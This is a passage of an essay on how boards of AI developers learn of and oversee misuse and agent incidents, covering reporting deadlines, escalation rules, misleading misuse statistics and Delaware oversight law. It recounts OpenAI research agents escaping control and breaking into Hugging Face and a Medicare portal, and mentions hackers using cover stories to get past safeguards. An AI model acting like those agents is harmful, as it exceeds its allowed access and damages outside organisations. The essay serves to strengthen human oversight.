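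| EU code of practice | A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU code of practice | A death | 10 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | 72 hours after determining that one occurred |

None of these deadlines covers reports to directors. If a board relied on quarterly papers that closed 14 days before the meeting, New York would always hear before the directors did. So would the European AI Office in cases with a deadline of ten days or less. With a 15-day deadline, the directors could hear within that time only if the finding came on the last day before the papers closed, a chance of about 1 in 91. The EU code requires updates at least every four weeks while an incident remains unresolved. Directors would wait an average of 60 days for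 a quarterly paper, and by then the European AI Office could have an initial report on a hacking case and one update.

A general counsel about to report a catastrophe to the state would almost certainly call the board first. A company could make this a rule by requiring staff to send directors a copy of every such report on the day they file it.

That rule would still not cover most misuse. California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. GTG-1002 broke into a handful of organisations but caused no known harm on that scale, so SB 53 probably wouldn't have required a report. New York's similar definition would probably exclude the break-ins too. The EU code might have covered them as a serious cybersecurity breach.

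A small fraud on bank customers, most propaganda campaigns, and bioweapons research that a classifier blocked would probably fall outside all three rules. The rules also generally apply only once someone has been harmed or a model has escaped control. A disagreement among staff about whether a user is planning a shooting, like the one at OpenAI over Jesse Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025, wouldn't trigger a report if nobody had yet been hurt. Directors therefore can't treat the absence of a regulatory report as evidence that the safeguards are working.

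### The Hugging Face timeline

The best public record of how and how fast a warning moved through an AI developer comes from the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. It was an agent incident, so it involved different staff and systems from those that handle misuse.

An internal team noticed related activity in late May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and on-call staff decided they didn't need to stop the test. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July after one of its internal services failed. The leaders handling it didn't understand the significance of what the other team had seen in May, and testing resumed after some repairs.

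The breach took place from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as an ordinary customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, according to OpenAI's technical report. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI's investigators to the agents' activity, and by 20 July they had linked it to the breach. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

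OpenAI (2026) wrote in that announcement that management was "regularly briefing" the SSC, which was overseeing the review, on new controls. OpenAI updated the page later in July, but the sentence about briefings appears to be from the original text. If so, the committee heard within about two days of the alert, much sooner than it would have through a quarterly paper.

There is no public evidence that any director heard about the warnings in May and June. If the people running the July response didn't grasp what had happened in May, the SSC probably didn't either. OpenAI writes in its account of the initial response that teams reported regularly to "executive leadership", but it doesn't mention directors.

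A routine quarterly report might not have reached directors before the breach began on 11 July, about 46 days after an agent first reached the internet on 26 May. On the earlier assumptions, an observation made on 26 May would have had roughly a one in three chance of appearing in a quarterly paper before the breach. With a three-day trigger, directors could have heard by the end of May. They would still have depended on engineers to stop the tests, but they could have asked who had authority to do that and why nobody had used it.

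Almost all of this chronology comes from OpenAI. It commissioned an outside review by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, but according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), it asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, so they weren't asked to examine why the earlier warnings went no further. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the weeks before the attack. In his complaint, he also says OpenAI claimed it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, which doesn't match OpenAI's account of its own alert on 19 July. The case may resolve this discrepancy, which affects when any duty to inform directors would have begun.

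It isn't clear that OpenAI had to tell a regulator about the incident either. The Next Web notes that the EU's reporting duties apply once a model is on the market, and the research model that did most of the damage never was. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI does sell, played a smaller part with its usual safeguards reduced, so it's arguable whether those duties applied. It's also unclear whether OpenAI had to report the incident in California, since nobody died or was injured and the agents' conduct may not have met the state's test for deception. The state's complaint cites its unfair competition and public nuisance laws on its first page, not SB 53.

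### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved some data that wasn't public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages released to parliament to reconstruct what followed.

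OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. That was 29 days later, longer than any of the regulators' deadlines above, and 83 days after the breach itself.

The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, and nobody at the agency noticed it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. OpenAI was responsible for the first month's delay and for choosing a poor address, but the remaining days show that a warning can also be delayed within the organisation that receives it.

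Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. He said OpenAI had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information" (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026). He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. OpenAI has since promised to notify affected parties immediately and update them regularly, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

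Kwon was explaining the delay in telling Australia, and the reports of his evidence don't show when OpenAI's directors heard about the Medicare breach. The SSC was already overseeing the Hugging Face review in August, so management had an obvious opportunity to tell it then. But if management also wanted more facts before telling the directors, the directors might have heard no sooner than Services Australia did. OpenAI's internal messages aren't public, so outsiders can't tell on what day the warning reached the SSC. They can follow it almost hour by hour within the Australian government, whose internal messages are now public.

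OpenAI and other developers often disclosed such breakouts weeks or months after they happened, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them, according to a Reuters story in Hindustan Times, *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

### What a workable trigger specifies

A rule that staff must promptly escalate "serious" cases would have made little difference in May or June, because the people who saw the warnings evidently didn't think them serious enough. A better rule would describe severity in terms that staff can check. For misuse, it could cover any case where a user got past a safeguard and then broke into an outside organisation, or came close to obtaining a working method for making a biological weapon. It should also cover any finding that contradicts something management told the board, even if the harm was small.

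The rule also needs to specify how confident investigators must be before the board is told, because they are rarely certain in the first few days. Requiring proof would repeat the Medicare delay. A company could require stronger evidence of a fraud ring than of someone close to making a nerve agent, since waiting is much more dangerous in the second case. In September 2026 OpenAI published a framework for disclosing agent incidents in which it promised to favour transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to the Reuters story, so it would be odd for the company to require more certainty before telling its own directors.

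The rule should name the person responsible for sending the warning. If it names only "the security organisation", an analyst may assume that her manager has told the board, while the manager assumes that the lawyers have. For misuse, the natural sender is the head of the threat intelligence team, with a deputy for when she is away. The rule should also name the recipient, probably the committee's chair, so that someone is responsible for reading the warning.

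The time limit should run from the first credible suspicion. If it ran from the end of the investigation, staff could delay reporting by prolonging the investigation. A short notice within 72 hours could set out what investigators know, what they don't know and when they will write again. Directors would then understand that the facts might change, which addresses much of the concern about telling them too early.

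OpenAI's new rules for its engineers go further in one respect. For the most severe alerts about its models' behaviour, responders must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A 30-minute deadline would be pointless for directors, who work part-time and can't shut anything down themselves. But a company could apply the same default by requiring the head of threat intelligence to notify the chair of any case she hasn't ruled out within 72 hours. OpenAI's published summary of the new rules covers which teams must respond and who can stop or restart a run, but doesn't mention notifying directors.

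Finally, staff should record each decision not to escalate, with the date, the reason and the name of the person who made it. The decision on 27 June to let the test continue may have been reasonable given what the on-call staff knew. With a written record, the leaders who took over on 5 July could have found that decision and reconsidered it. A quarterly count would show directors whether the trigger was in use without requiring them to read every entry. If the count showed forty decisions not to escalate and no escalations, directors would have reason to ask why.

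### False alarms and delay

A sensitive trigger will sometimes alert directors to cases that turn out not to be serious. Let *p* be the probability that a case is serious, *F* the harm done by a false alarm and *D* the extra harm if directors hear of a serious case only through the next routine report. Escalating is worthwhile when *p* × *D* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, that is, when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *D*). If delay does nineteen times as much harm as a false alarm, staff should escalate any case with more than a 5 per cent chance of being serious, but the threshold rises to 50 per cent if the two do equal harm.

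Nobody can measure *F* and *D* precisely, but the formula helps explain why one threshold won't suit every case. *D* is large when there is a decision only directors can make, such as whether to overrule management and restrict a profitable model. It is small when the threat intelligence team has already banned the accounts and the safeguard needs only a routine repair. *F* grows with the number of alarms, because a director who reads the first few carefully may skim the fiftieth.

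Directors could easily receive more cases than they can handle. Based on the 33 and 56 per cent shares in Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts, a trigger set at medium risk would have sent them roughly 275 to 465 cases in a year, or at least five a week. Agent incidents would add more, since OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations about them by early October 2026.

A company could reserve immediate notice for a few kinds of cases and put less certain ones in a one-page weekly note to the committee's chair. Those findings would wait three or four days on average and a week at most. The chair could ignore most of the notes, and someone would still have had six weeks to notice a warning like the one in late May.

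## Whether directors can interpret the evidence

Even when directors learn of a misuse finding on time, they may see it only as part of a total. A rising total can be good or bad news, and directors can't tell which unless they know how the company produced that total.

### Why misuse counts mislead

A count of banned accounts covers only the misuse that the company detected, so a company that stopped looking for misuse would report none. The count rises when more people misuse the model, but also when staff improve a classifier, lower the threshold for flagging a conversation or hire more analysts. It falls when attackers learn to avoid detection.

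The number of misuse cases also depends on the number of users. If a chatbot gains a quarter more users, it will probably gain roughly a quarter more fraudsters, even if the safeguards work as well as before. A paper about hacking might do better to compare cases with the amount of agent activity than with the number of users, because one person running automated agents may send a model more requests than a thousand ordinary customers.

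Companies also have to decide what counts as one case. If investigators discover that 30 of 80 banned accounts belong to a single gang, the company has banned at most 51 separate offenders. A team that gets better at linking accounts may therefore report fewer offenders even if the amount of misuse has not changed.

Identifying the offenders is even harder. Investigators could use the same evidence to describe them as "Chinese state hackers" or as "people who keep Chinese office hours", and a director deciding whether to involve a government needs to know which description the investigators would defend.

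### A worked example

Suppose a company bans 40 accounts for bank fraud in one quarter and 80 in the next. A chart of these bans in the board paper would make it look as if fraud had doubled. But the company estimates that it caught 40 per cent of cases in the first quarter and 70 per cent in the second, and its users grew from 10 million to 12.5 million.

Assume that every ban was correct and that each account is one case. Dividing the bans by the share detected gives the estimated total:

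- First quarter: 40 / 0.4 = 100 cases, or 10 per million users.
- Second quarter: 80 / 0.7 = about 114 cases, or 9.1 per million users.

Fraud grew by about 14 per cent, but the rate per user fell by about 9 per cent. The number of cases the company missed also fell, from 60 to 34. The chart would have alarmed directors even though the safeguards were probably working better that quarter.

The conclusion depends heavily on the second detection rate. If detection hadn't improved, the same 80 bans would imply 200 cases, and the rate per user would have risen by 60 per cent.

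| Share detected in the second quarter | Estimated cases | Change in the rate per user |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (no improvement) | 200 | Up 60% |
| 0.5 | 160 | Up 28% |
| 0.64 | 125 | No change |
| 0.7 | 114 | Down 9% |
| 0.8 | 100 | Down 20% |

A director who knew only the number of bans couldn't tell which of these rows was correct. A director who also had the company's estimated rate of 0.7 should ask how certain that estimate was, because if the true rate were below 0.64, fraud would be growing faster than the number of users.

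Wrong bans would distort the result in the other direction. If one in eight of the second quarter's bans was of an innocent user, such as a trainer teaching bank staff to recognise scams, only 70 were correct. The estimate would drop to 100 cases, and the rate per user would have fallen by 20 per cent. Successful appeals give some idea of how many bans were wrong, though many innocent users probably open another account instead of appealing.

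### Where a detection rate comes from

A company can't count the cases it missed, so it has to estimate its detection rate indirectly. One method compares the cases it caught with cases reported by others. Suppose banks later report 20 accounts that fraudsters used in the first quarter, and the company had already banned 8 of them. That suggests it caught 8 / 20, or 40 per cent, of all cases.

With so few reports, the estimate is rough. A 95 per cent confidence interval for 8 out of 20 runs from about 0.19 to 0.64, so the 40 bans could represent about 60 to 210 cases. If the company had already banned 14 of another 20 accounts reported for the second quarter, the range would be about 90 to 175. These ranges overlap so much that directors couldn't be confident that fraud had risen or fallen.

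The method also assumes that banks and the company find cases independently. But both may catch mainly clumsy fraudsters, in which case the company would overestimate its detection rate and careful fraudsters would barely appear in the figures.

Staff could instead open test accounts, imitate fraudsters and see how many of the accounts the company catches. They would learn how well it detects known methods, but little about new ones. Reading a random sample of accounts would avoid that problem, but misuse is too rare for a small sample to measure it. At 10 cases per million users, a sample of 10,000 accounts would probably contain none, and staff would have to read thousands of innocent people's conversations.

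A company may reasonably decide that it can't give a single detection rate. It should then give directors a range, or at least tell them what changed in its detection that quarter. It could also run any new classifier on a sample of the previous quarter's traffic, if it still has the data, so that directors can compare the two quarters on the same basis.

### What a usable board paper would contain

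No frontier developer appears to have published a board paper on misuse, so outsiders can't tell how well current papers meet directors' needs. A good board paper on misuse could be quite short.

The first page would give the number of cases of each main kind of misuse, the number of users or requests they came from, and the estimated detection rate with its range. It would also list any changes in definitions or detection since the last paper. Separate figures for each kind matter because a company may be good at catching spam but poor at catching hackers, and a single total would mostly reflect the spam.

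The most severe cases should be described in full, because averages can't convey them. For each one, the paper should explain what the user was trying to do, how they got past the safeguards, how long they went unnoticed and who noticed them. It should also describe the harm, how confident the investigators are about who was responsible, and what they still don't know. A case the company learned about from a victim's phone call reflects worse on its detection than one its own classifier caught on the first day, even if the harm was the same.

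Directors also need to know what the model added beyond other tools. A fraudster who used it to correct his spelling could have used a word processor instead, but one who used it to hold 500 convincing conversations at once might not have managed without it. Staff could estimate the difference by trying to repeat the task with a search engine, older software and freely available models. The estimate will usually be uncertain because nobody knows what the fraudster would have done without the model. Management also benefits from a low estimate, so the paper should include who made it and how.

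The paper should then relate each severe case to what management told the directors earlier. If management said in the launch paper that the model resisted cover stories, the new paper should quote that sentence and explain whether the case contradicts it. The paper should also include cases that support an earlier judgement, because directors who read only about failures cannot tell how often the safeguards held.

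Finally, the paper should include the views of staff who disagreed, in their own words. Anthropic's directors already get internal feedback with each Risk Report. In a misuse paper, directors would learn more from two paragraphs by an investigator who thought the company should have called the police than from a note that "views differed". Management could reply underneath. Staff would need to be able to write anonymously, because an investigator who expects trouble from her manager will probably write something bland.

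### The backgrounds of current members

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee appears to have five members. Its chair, Zico Kolter, studies how to make machine learning systems withstand attack. When he joined the board, OpenAI (2024) noted that his team had developed automated ways of getting past language models' safeguards. He can therefore draw on direct experience when management claims that a safeguard is hard to defeat.

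Paul Christiano worked on an important method for training models using human feedback. According to the OpenAI Foundation, his work for the US government has included evaluating frontier models for capabilities that matter to national security. He was also one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

Two other members have dealt with attackers or online platforms. Paul Nakasone commanded US Cyber Command (Fortune, 2025) and led the National Security Agency. Adam D'Angelo runs the question-and-answer website Quora and was chief technology officer of Facebook, according to Inside Philanthropy. The fifth member, Nicole Seligman, is a lawyer and former general counsel of Sony. None of the five is primarily a biologist, so the committee might need outside help with a case involving a pathogen.

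The two members of Anthropic's Safety and Risk Committee have less obvious technical experience of AI or security. Vas Narasimhan is a physician-scientist who has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, Anthropic says. Drug companies face a similar problem with side effects, because the number of reports depends partly on how many doctors report them. Chris Liddell was chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors before working in the Trump White House. He will have read many board papers, but mostly on subjects other than AI misuse.

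The trust has four members and one vacancy, which arose in August when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). The chair, Neil Buddy Shah, heads the Clinton Health Access Initiative and earlier co-founded IDinsight, which measures whether development programmes work. According to Anthropic, Richard Fontaine has worked at the National Security Council and the State Department and spent four years on the Defense Policy Board. Ben Bernanke is an economist whose research covers banking crises, and the company expects him to contribute particularly to its work on AI's economic effects.

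Christopher Stubbs used supernovae to help show that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. Astronomers who do this work have to allow for supernovae too faint for their telescopes to detect. Undetected misuse poses a similar problem, except that hackers hide on purpose. Kahn adds that Stubbs belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on defence, and has written about whether other researchers can reproduce AI-assisted work.

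In its prospectus, Anthropic says the trust is meant to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The current trustees have clear experience in the last three, but none built a career mainly in AI safety. The trust may consider this when it fills its vacancy.

Anthropic's board may also have an opening. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, says that the trust elected both Liddell and Narasimhan and that one of its four board seats was empty in early October. The trust could fill that seat with someone who has investigated online crime or run a threat intelligence team.

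These biographies show what the directors have worked on, but not how well they would interpret a misuse paper. A retired general may have relied on analysts for this kind of calculation, and a lawyer with no technical training may be the first to ask what share of cases the company missed. The committees' minutes would be much better evidence, but they aren't public.

### Do expert directors help?

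No study appears to have tested whether expert directors improve oversight of AI misuse. Research on banks, cybersecurity and product safety offers some guidance, but its results are mixed.

The most encouraging result comes from *Subprime Crisis and Board (In-)Competence* (Hau and Thum, 2009), which examined the careers of 593 supervisory board members at Germany's 29 largest banks. Banks whose boards had less experience of finance tended to lose more in the financial crisis. Much of the contrast was between state-owned banks, which had less experienced boards, and private ones. State ownership may have led to bad investments for other reasons, such as political pressure, so the study can't show that adding financiers to the boards would have prevented the losses.

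American banks showed nearly the opposite pattern. Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014), in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, found that banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the crisis and performed worse during it. The experts may have understood the risks and supported taking them because shareholders stood to gain.

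A director who understands how fraudsters exploit a chatbot might still support selling it if the profits are large enough. Expertise is therefore more likely to protect the victims if directors also have a duty to consider them, as OpenAI's directors do in safety and security decisions.

The best-known cybersecurity result shows how detection complicates the evidence. *The Relationship between Board-Level Technology Committees and Reported Security Breaches* (Higgs, Pinsker, Smith and colleagues, 2016) studied breaches reported between 2005 and 2014. Companies with a technology committee on the board were more likely to report a breach in a given year, mainly if the committee was recently formed. The committees are unlikely to have caused the breaches. Companies may have set them up because they were already under attack, or the committees may have led staff to find and disclose more breaches.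 The study measured whether a committee existed, but not what its members knew.

Wowak, Ball, Post and colleagues (2021), in *The Influence of Female Directors on Product Recall Decisions*, analysed 4,271 medical product recalls at 92 companies between 2002 and 2013. Companies with women on the board announced the most serious recalls 28 days sooner, a reduction of about 35 per cent, and made many more recalls for minor defects, probably because they were readier to admit a problem rather than because their products were worse. The study suggests that the make-up of a board can affect how a company responds to evidence of harm, but it looked at directors' sex and not their expertise, so it doesn't show whether a safety engineer on the board would have the same effect.

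In 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed requiring listed companies to disclose which directors had cybersecurity expertise. It dropped the requirement from its final rule in 2023, partly because it accepted that directors with broad experience of managing risk can often oversee cybersecurity without being specialists. That view is reasonable when management gives directors a clear account, but less reassuring when the main worry is what management has left out.

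All these studies compare companies that chose their own directors, so they can't separate the effect of expertise from whatever led a company to seek it. The evidence is too weak to justify requiring an expert on every board, but it gives no reason to think that directors can manage without any access to expertise.

### Five ways to help

Companies can give directors that access in several ways.

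| Remedy | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An expert director | Can ask follow-up questions, see confidential papers and vote | Knows some fields much better than others, and has little time |
| Independent advisers | The committee can choose a specialist for each problem | Directors must first notice that they need one |
| Committee staff | Can read the underlying cases and track figures between meetings | May come to depend on the managers who supply the data |
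| Training | Cheap, and reaches every member | Won't teach anyone to judge a classifier |
| Outside review | Can test management's methods without management's interests | Happens occasionally, and reviewers see only what their terms allow |

For misuse, staff would probably make the most difference. One analyst working for the committee could recalculate the detection rate, read a sample of closed cases and tell members that the definition of "fraud" had changed since the spring. Even an expert director can't do this in a few days a quarter. The committee should hire the analyst, set her pay and decide whether she keeps the job. Otherwise, she would have the same reasons as other employees to avoid embarrassing management.

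Training is still worth doing because it takes so little time. An hour with the example of the 40 and 80 bans would prepare most directors to ask about detection and user numbers, but it wouldn't help them judge management's estimate of 0.7.

Advisers are most useful in unusual cases, such as a suspected attempt to make a toxin, that even a committee of AI researchers would lack the expertise to judge. Outside reviewers are better suited to checking how a company measures misuse. Anthropic's trust can request a review of a Risk Report, and that review might cover the company's method. The outside evaluators that the company plans to embed might check it more often. A yearly check of the detection rate would give directors some reason to trust the quarterly figures.

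### When one expert speaks for everyone

An expert can also make a board worse at questioning management if the other directors stop thinking about the subject. If Kolter told the SSC that a safeguard looked sound, a lawyer or a retired general would find it awkward to disagree, so management would only have to convince Kolter. The danger is greater when the expert also chairs the committee, as Kolter does, because the chair usually guides the discussion.

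*When Experts Become Liabilities* (Almandoz and Tilcsik, 2016) provides some support for this worry. It found that American community banks with a higher proportion of bankers on their boards were more likely to fail when they faced great uncertainty. The proposed explanations included overconfidence, fixed habits of thought and less disagreement among directors. AI misuse is also an uncertain field, but the study was about boards with many experts from the same industry. It is therefore a better argument against filling a committee with AI researchers than against appointing a single researcher.

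Directors without an expert would also defer to someone, most likely the executive presenting the paper. An independent expert may be wrong, but she has less reason to defend a safeguard the executive approved. The objection therefore applies mainly to how a committee uses its expert.

A committee can reduce the danger with simple habits. Members could submit questions before the meeting, and the expert could speak last. She should explain her reasoning well enough for the others to repeat it, including what evidence would change her mind. Having two experts from different fields would also help, especially if they disagreed. The SSC is fairly well placed to do this, since Kolter and Christiano know how models work and Nakasone knows how states attack networks.

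Directors without technical knowledge can still ask why a case took seven weeks to reach the board, who disagreed with the decision, and whether the paper contradicts the previous one. An expert absorbed in the details of a classifier may forget to ask these questions.

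## What the law requires directors to know

Directors can ask management for better reports on misuse at any time. Delaware law also requires directors of companies incorporated there to make a good-faith effort to learn about serious risks to the company. Lawyers call this the oversight duty, and it applies to the directors of Anthropic, Alphabet and OpenAI. Microsoft is incorporated in Washington and SpaceX in Texas, where courts may consult Delaware decisions but don't have to follow them.

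### Two ways to breach the duty

The duty takes its name from Caremark International, a health care company that paid about $250 million after prosecutors accused it of paying doctors to refer patients. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to prevent this. In 1996 the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears the state's corporate cases, approved a settlement and explained what the directors had owed the company. They had to try in good faith to ensure that the company had a system for reporting timely information to them, including information about whether it was obeying the law. They would be liable only for something like "a sustained or systematic failure of the board to exercise oversight".

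The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this approach in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Two swindlers had run an investment fraud through accounts at AmSouth Bank, which paid $50 million in fines and penalties because its staff had failed to report suspicious transactions. The court rejected the claim against the directors because the bank had a reasonable compliance system, even though the system had failed in this case.

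After *Stone*, directors can breach the duty by making no effort to set up a reporting system, or by having one and consciously ignoring it or the warnings it produces. Either is a breach only if they knew they were failing to do their job.

Shareholders usually bring these claims on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company. Someone who lost money to a scammer using a chatbot couldn't sue the developer's directors under *Caremark*.

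### Warnings that stopped with management

For years almost every such claim failed. That began to change with *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a case about Blue Bell, an American ice cream maker. Listeria in its ice cream killed three people in 2015, and the company had to recall all its products.

VanHofwegen's *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a summary of the case, counts ten listeria reports that management received in the year before the outbreak. The shareholder who sued had obtained the board's minutes for that year and said they never mentioned the reports. According to Gallagher's *Food Safety Should Be a Top Board Priority* (2019), published by an insurance broker, the complaint and the minutes indicated that management told the board about the contamination and earlier regulatory failures only after the recall. The board had no food safety committee and no regular time to discuss food safety.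 Management had given the directors some favourable information about it, which made leaving out the listeria reports more misleading.

The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously let the suit proceed. It held that a court can infer a lack of good faith if the directors never tried to find out about a compliance problem that was "intrinsically critical" to the business (quoted in Jones Day, *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects*, 2019). The directors pointed out that government inspectors regularly visited the factories. The court replied that complying with regulations didn't show that the directors had "a system to monitor food safety at the board level" (Mondaq, *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors Oversight Obligations on Mission Critical Subjects*). By the same reasoning, an AI developer could file every report that regulators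 require and still have no adequate system for informing its directors.

The Court of Chancery applied *Marchand* to Boeing in 2021. Two of the company's 737 MAX aircraft had crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Before the first crash, people at Boeing knew that a flight-control program could push the aircraft's nose down if a single sensor failed. They also knew that a test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond, a delay that could have been fatal in flight. Employees had complained about safety and the pressure to build aircraft faster.

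According to the complaint, none of this reached the board. Its minutes showed no regular discussion of aircraft safety, and no committee was responsible for it. Management's routine reports to the directors dealt mainly with the business. After the first crash, the directors allegedly accepted management's assurances that the aircraft was safe and treated the crash largely as a public relations problem. The court let the shareholders argue both that the board had no system for monitoring safety and that it had ignored a warning.

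Both cases settled without a verdict, Blue Bell's for $60 million and Boeing's for $237.5 million, but the rulings still changed what lawyers tell directors. The law firm Weil Gotshal (2021) stressed that boards should document their oversight of critical safety risks in a form they can show to shareholders. Good minutes could help a director notice that nobody had mentioned misuse for a year, though they could also make a ten-minute discussion look like serious oversight.

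### Officers must report upward

The Court of Chancery ruled in January 2023 that a company's officers, its most senior executives, also have an oversight duty. The case concerned David Fairhurst, who ran human resources at McDonald's and allegedly ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment. The court held that officers must try in good faith to gather information about the areas they run and report serious warning signs to their superiors or the board. An officer may also have to report a particularly serious warning about someone else's area.

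This duty covers the executive in charge of safety at an AI developer, but probably not an analyst or the head of the threat intelligence team, who usually wouldn't be officers. Suppose the executive had assured the board that a model resisted hackers' cover stories, then learned that a state-backed group had used one successfully. If he deliberately withheld this from the board, he might breach the duty.

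He could meet the duty by telling the chief executive, who would then have to decide in good faith whether the directors needed to know. If he honestly thought the case was minor, he wouldn't be acting in bad faith, even if he was wrong. The duty may therefore deter executives from burying findings, but does little to stop them from leaving out findings they honestly consider minor.

### SolarWinds and crimes by outsiders

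Blue Bell and Boeing sold dangerous products and had to follow detailed safety laws. The directors of SolarWinds, which sells software for managing computer networks, faced a claim closer to one about AI misuse. Hackers, whom the shareholders identified as Russian, hid malicious code in SolarWinds' software updates and used it to attack the company's customers. The attack, discovered in December 2020, affected up to 18,000 customers, and SolarWinds' shares lost almost 40 per cent of their value.

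In *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022), the Delaware Court of Chancery described what a company's directors had heard about cybersecurity before an attack was discovered. Two board committees were responsible for the subject. Executives briefed one of them in February 2019, and that committee listed a possible further discussion for the following January, which never took place. The full board allegedly didn't discuss cybersecurity in the 26 months between the company's share sale and the discovery of the attack, and neither committee reported to it on the subject.

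In November 2019 an outsider also emailed the IT team to warn that the company was using the password "solarwinds123". The legal complaint didn't allege that anyone had told the directors.

Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock agreed that cybersecurity was "mission critical" for companies that provide services online. He wrote that the committees' conduct looked "far from ideal" in hindsight, but he dismissed the suit. The committees existed and met, so the board had a reporting system, even if a "subpar" one. The directors couldn't have ignored the password in bad faith because they didn't know about it. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the decision in May 2023.

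Under this ruling, an AI developer's directors would probably be safe from liability if one of their committees heard a single briefing on misuse in two years and told the rest of the board nothing. The password also shows how directors can be protected when warnings are filtered out before reaching them. Shareholders can't accuse directors of ignoring a warning they never received, and have to prove instead that the board made no real effort to set up a reporting system. A board can usually rebut that claim by showing that it had a committee and kept some minutes of its meetings.

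### Whether the duty covers misuse by customers

SolarWinds also benefited because it had not broken any law itself. The shareholders cited guidance on cybersecurity from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, and from the New York Stock Exchange. Glasscock found that neither set binding rules for managing cybersecurity risk. He did not need to decide whether directors can ever be liable for poor oversight of a business risk when the company has obeyed the law.

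The directors of an AI developer could argue that misuse is a business risk. Customers commit the crimes, and how much to spend on preventing them is a commercial judgement that courts are reluctant to second-guess. In an earlier case about customer data stolen from the hotel company Marriott, the Court of Chancery observed that the company "was the victim of an illegal act rather than the perpetrator". According to Glasscock, no Delaware court had imposed liability solely for failing to monitor business risk.

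Shareholders could reply that the developer isn't the victim. If a gang uses a chatbot to rob bank customers, the developer may earn subscription fees from the gang. That makes the developer look more like Blue Bell, whose product hurt outsiders, than like Marriott. But SolarWinds' product also carried an attack to other people, and the claim against its directors still failed.

Shareholders have a better argument under *Stone*. Criminals opened accounts at AmSouth and used its ordinary services, much as they open accounts with a chatbot. The directors' duty was relevant because the law required the bank to report suspicious transactions. A later case against Facebook's directors also began with misuse by an outsider, the consultancy Cambridge Analytica, which obtained users' data. The shareholders alleged that Facebook had broken a Federal Trade Commission privacy order, and their case reached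 trial in 2025 before the parties settled.

Misuse is therefore most likely to lead to a successful claim if the developer has itself broken the law. Morris James' *Court of Chancery Finds That Complaint Fails To Adequately Plead Caremark Claim* notes that the claims that survive have generally involved violations of law or regulation. A court could go further in an extreme case, and Glasscock said he could imagine one, but shareholders would take a considerable risk by relying on that.

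New AI statutes change whether directors need to know about some findings. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. If a company promised in its framework to screen requests for help with biological weapons and then stopped doing so, it could be breaking the law. Its directors would then need some way to hear about the failure. JD Supra's *Evolving Caremark Duties* similarly concludes from SolarWinds that directors should oversee compliance wherever binding cybersecurity rules apply.

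SB 53 covers only catastrophic risks that are "foreseeable and material" (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025), so it doesn't apply to most misuse. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight and the harm is large enough. The GTG-1002 campaign probably meets neither condition, since its operators approved the main steps and it caused no known harm on that scale. New York's RAISE Act will add similar duties when it takes effect in January 2027.

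No Delaware court appears to have ruled on directors' oversight of AI misuse, so the table gives likely outcomes based on the older cases.

| Example | Law the developer may have broken | Prospects for an oversight claim |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers use a cover story to get help from a model | Probably none | Poor, as in SolarWinds |
| A gang writes scam messages with a chatbot | Probably none | Poor |
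| A chatbot makes sexual images of children | Laws against producing or distributing such images | Better, especially if the board had no way to hear about it |
| A developer switches off a bioweapons safeguard promised in its published framework | SB 53 | Better, if directors had no reporting system or ignored a warning |

### Proving bad faith with fewer records

Even in the more promising cases, shareholders must prove bad faith. Delaware lets companies protect their directors from paying damages for carelessness, even gross carelessness, and most large companies do so. A director who should have asked about misuse but never thought to would probably owe nothing, while one who knew that the board needed the information and chose not to seek it might be liable.

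Shareholders also need detailed evidence before they can use a lawsuit to obtain internal documents. They normally have to ask the board to bring the claim, unless they can show that at least half the directors couldn't consider the request impartially. In an oversight case, this requires specific facts suggesting that those directors are likely to be liable.

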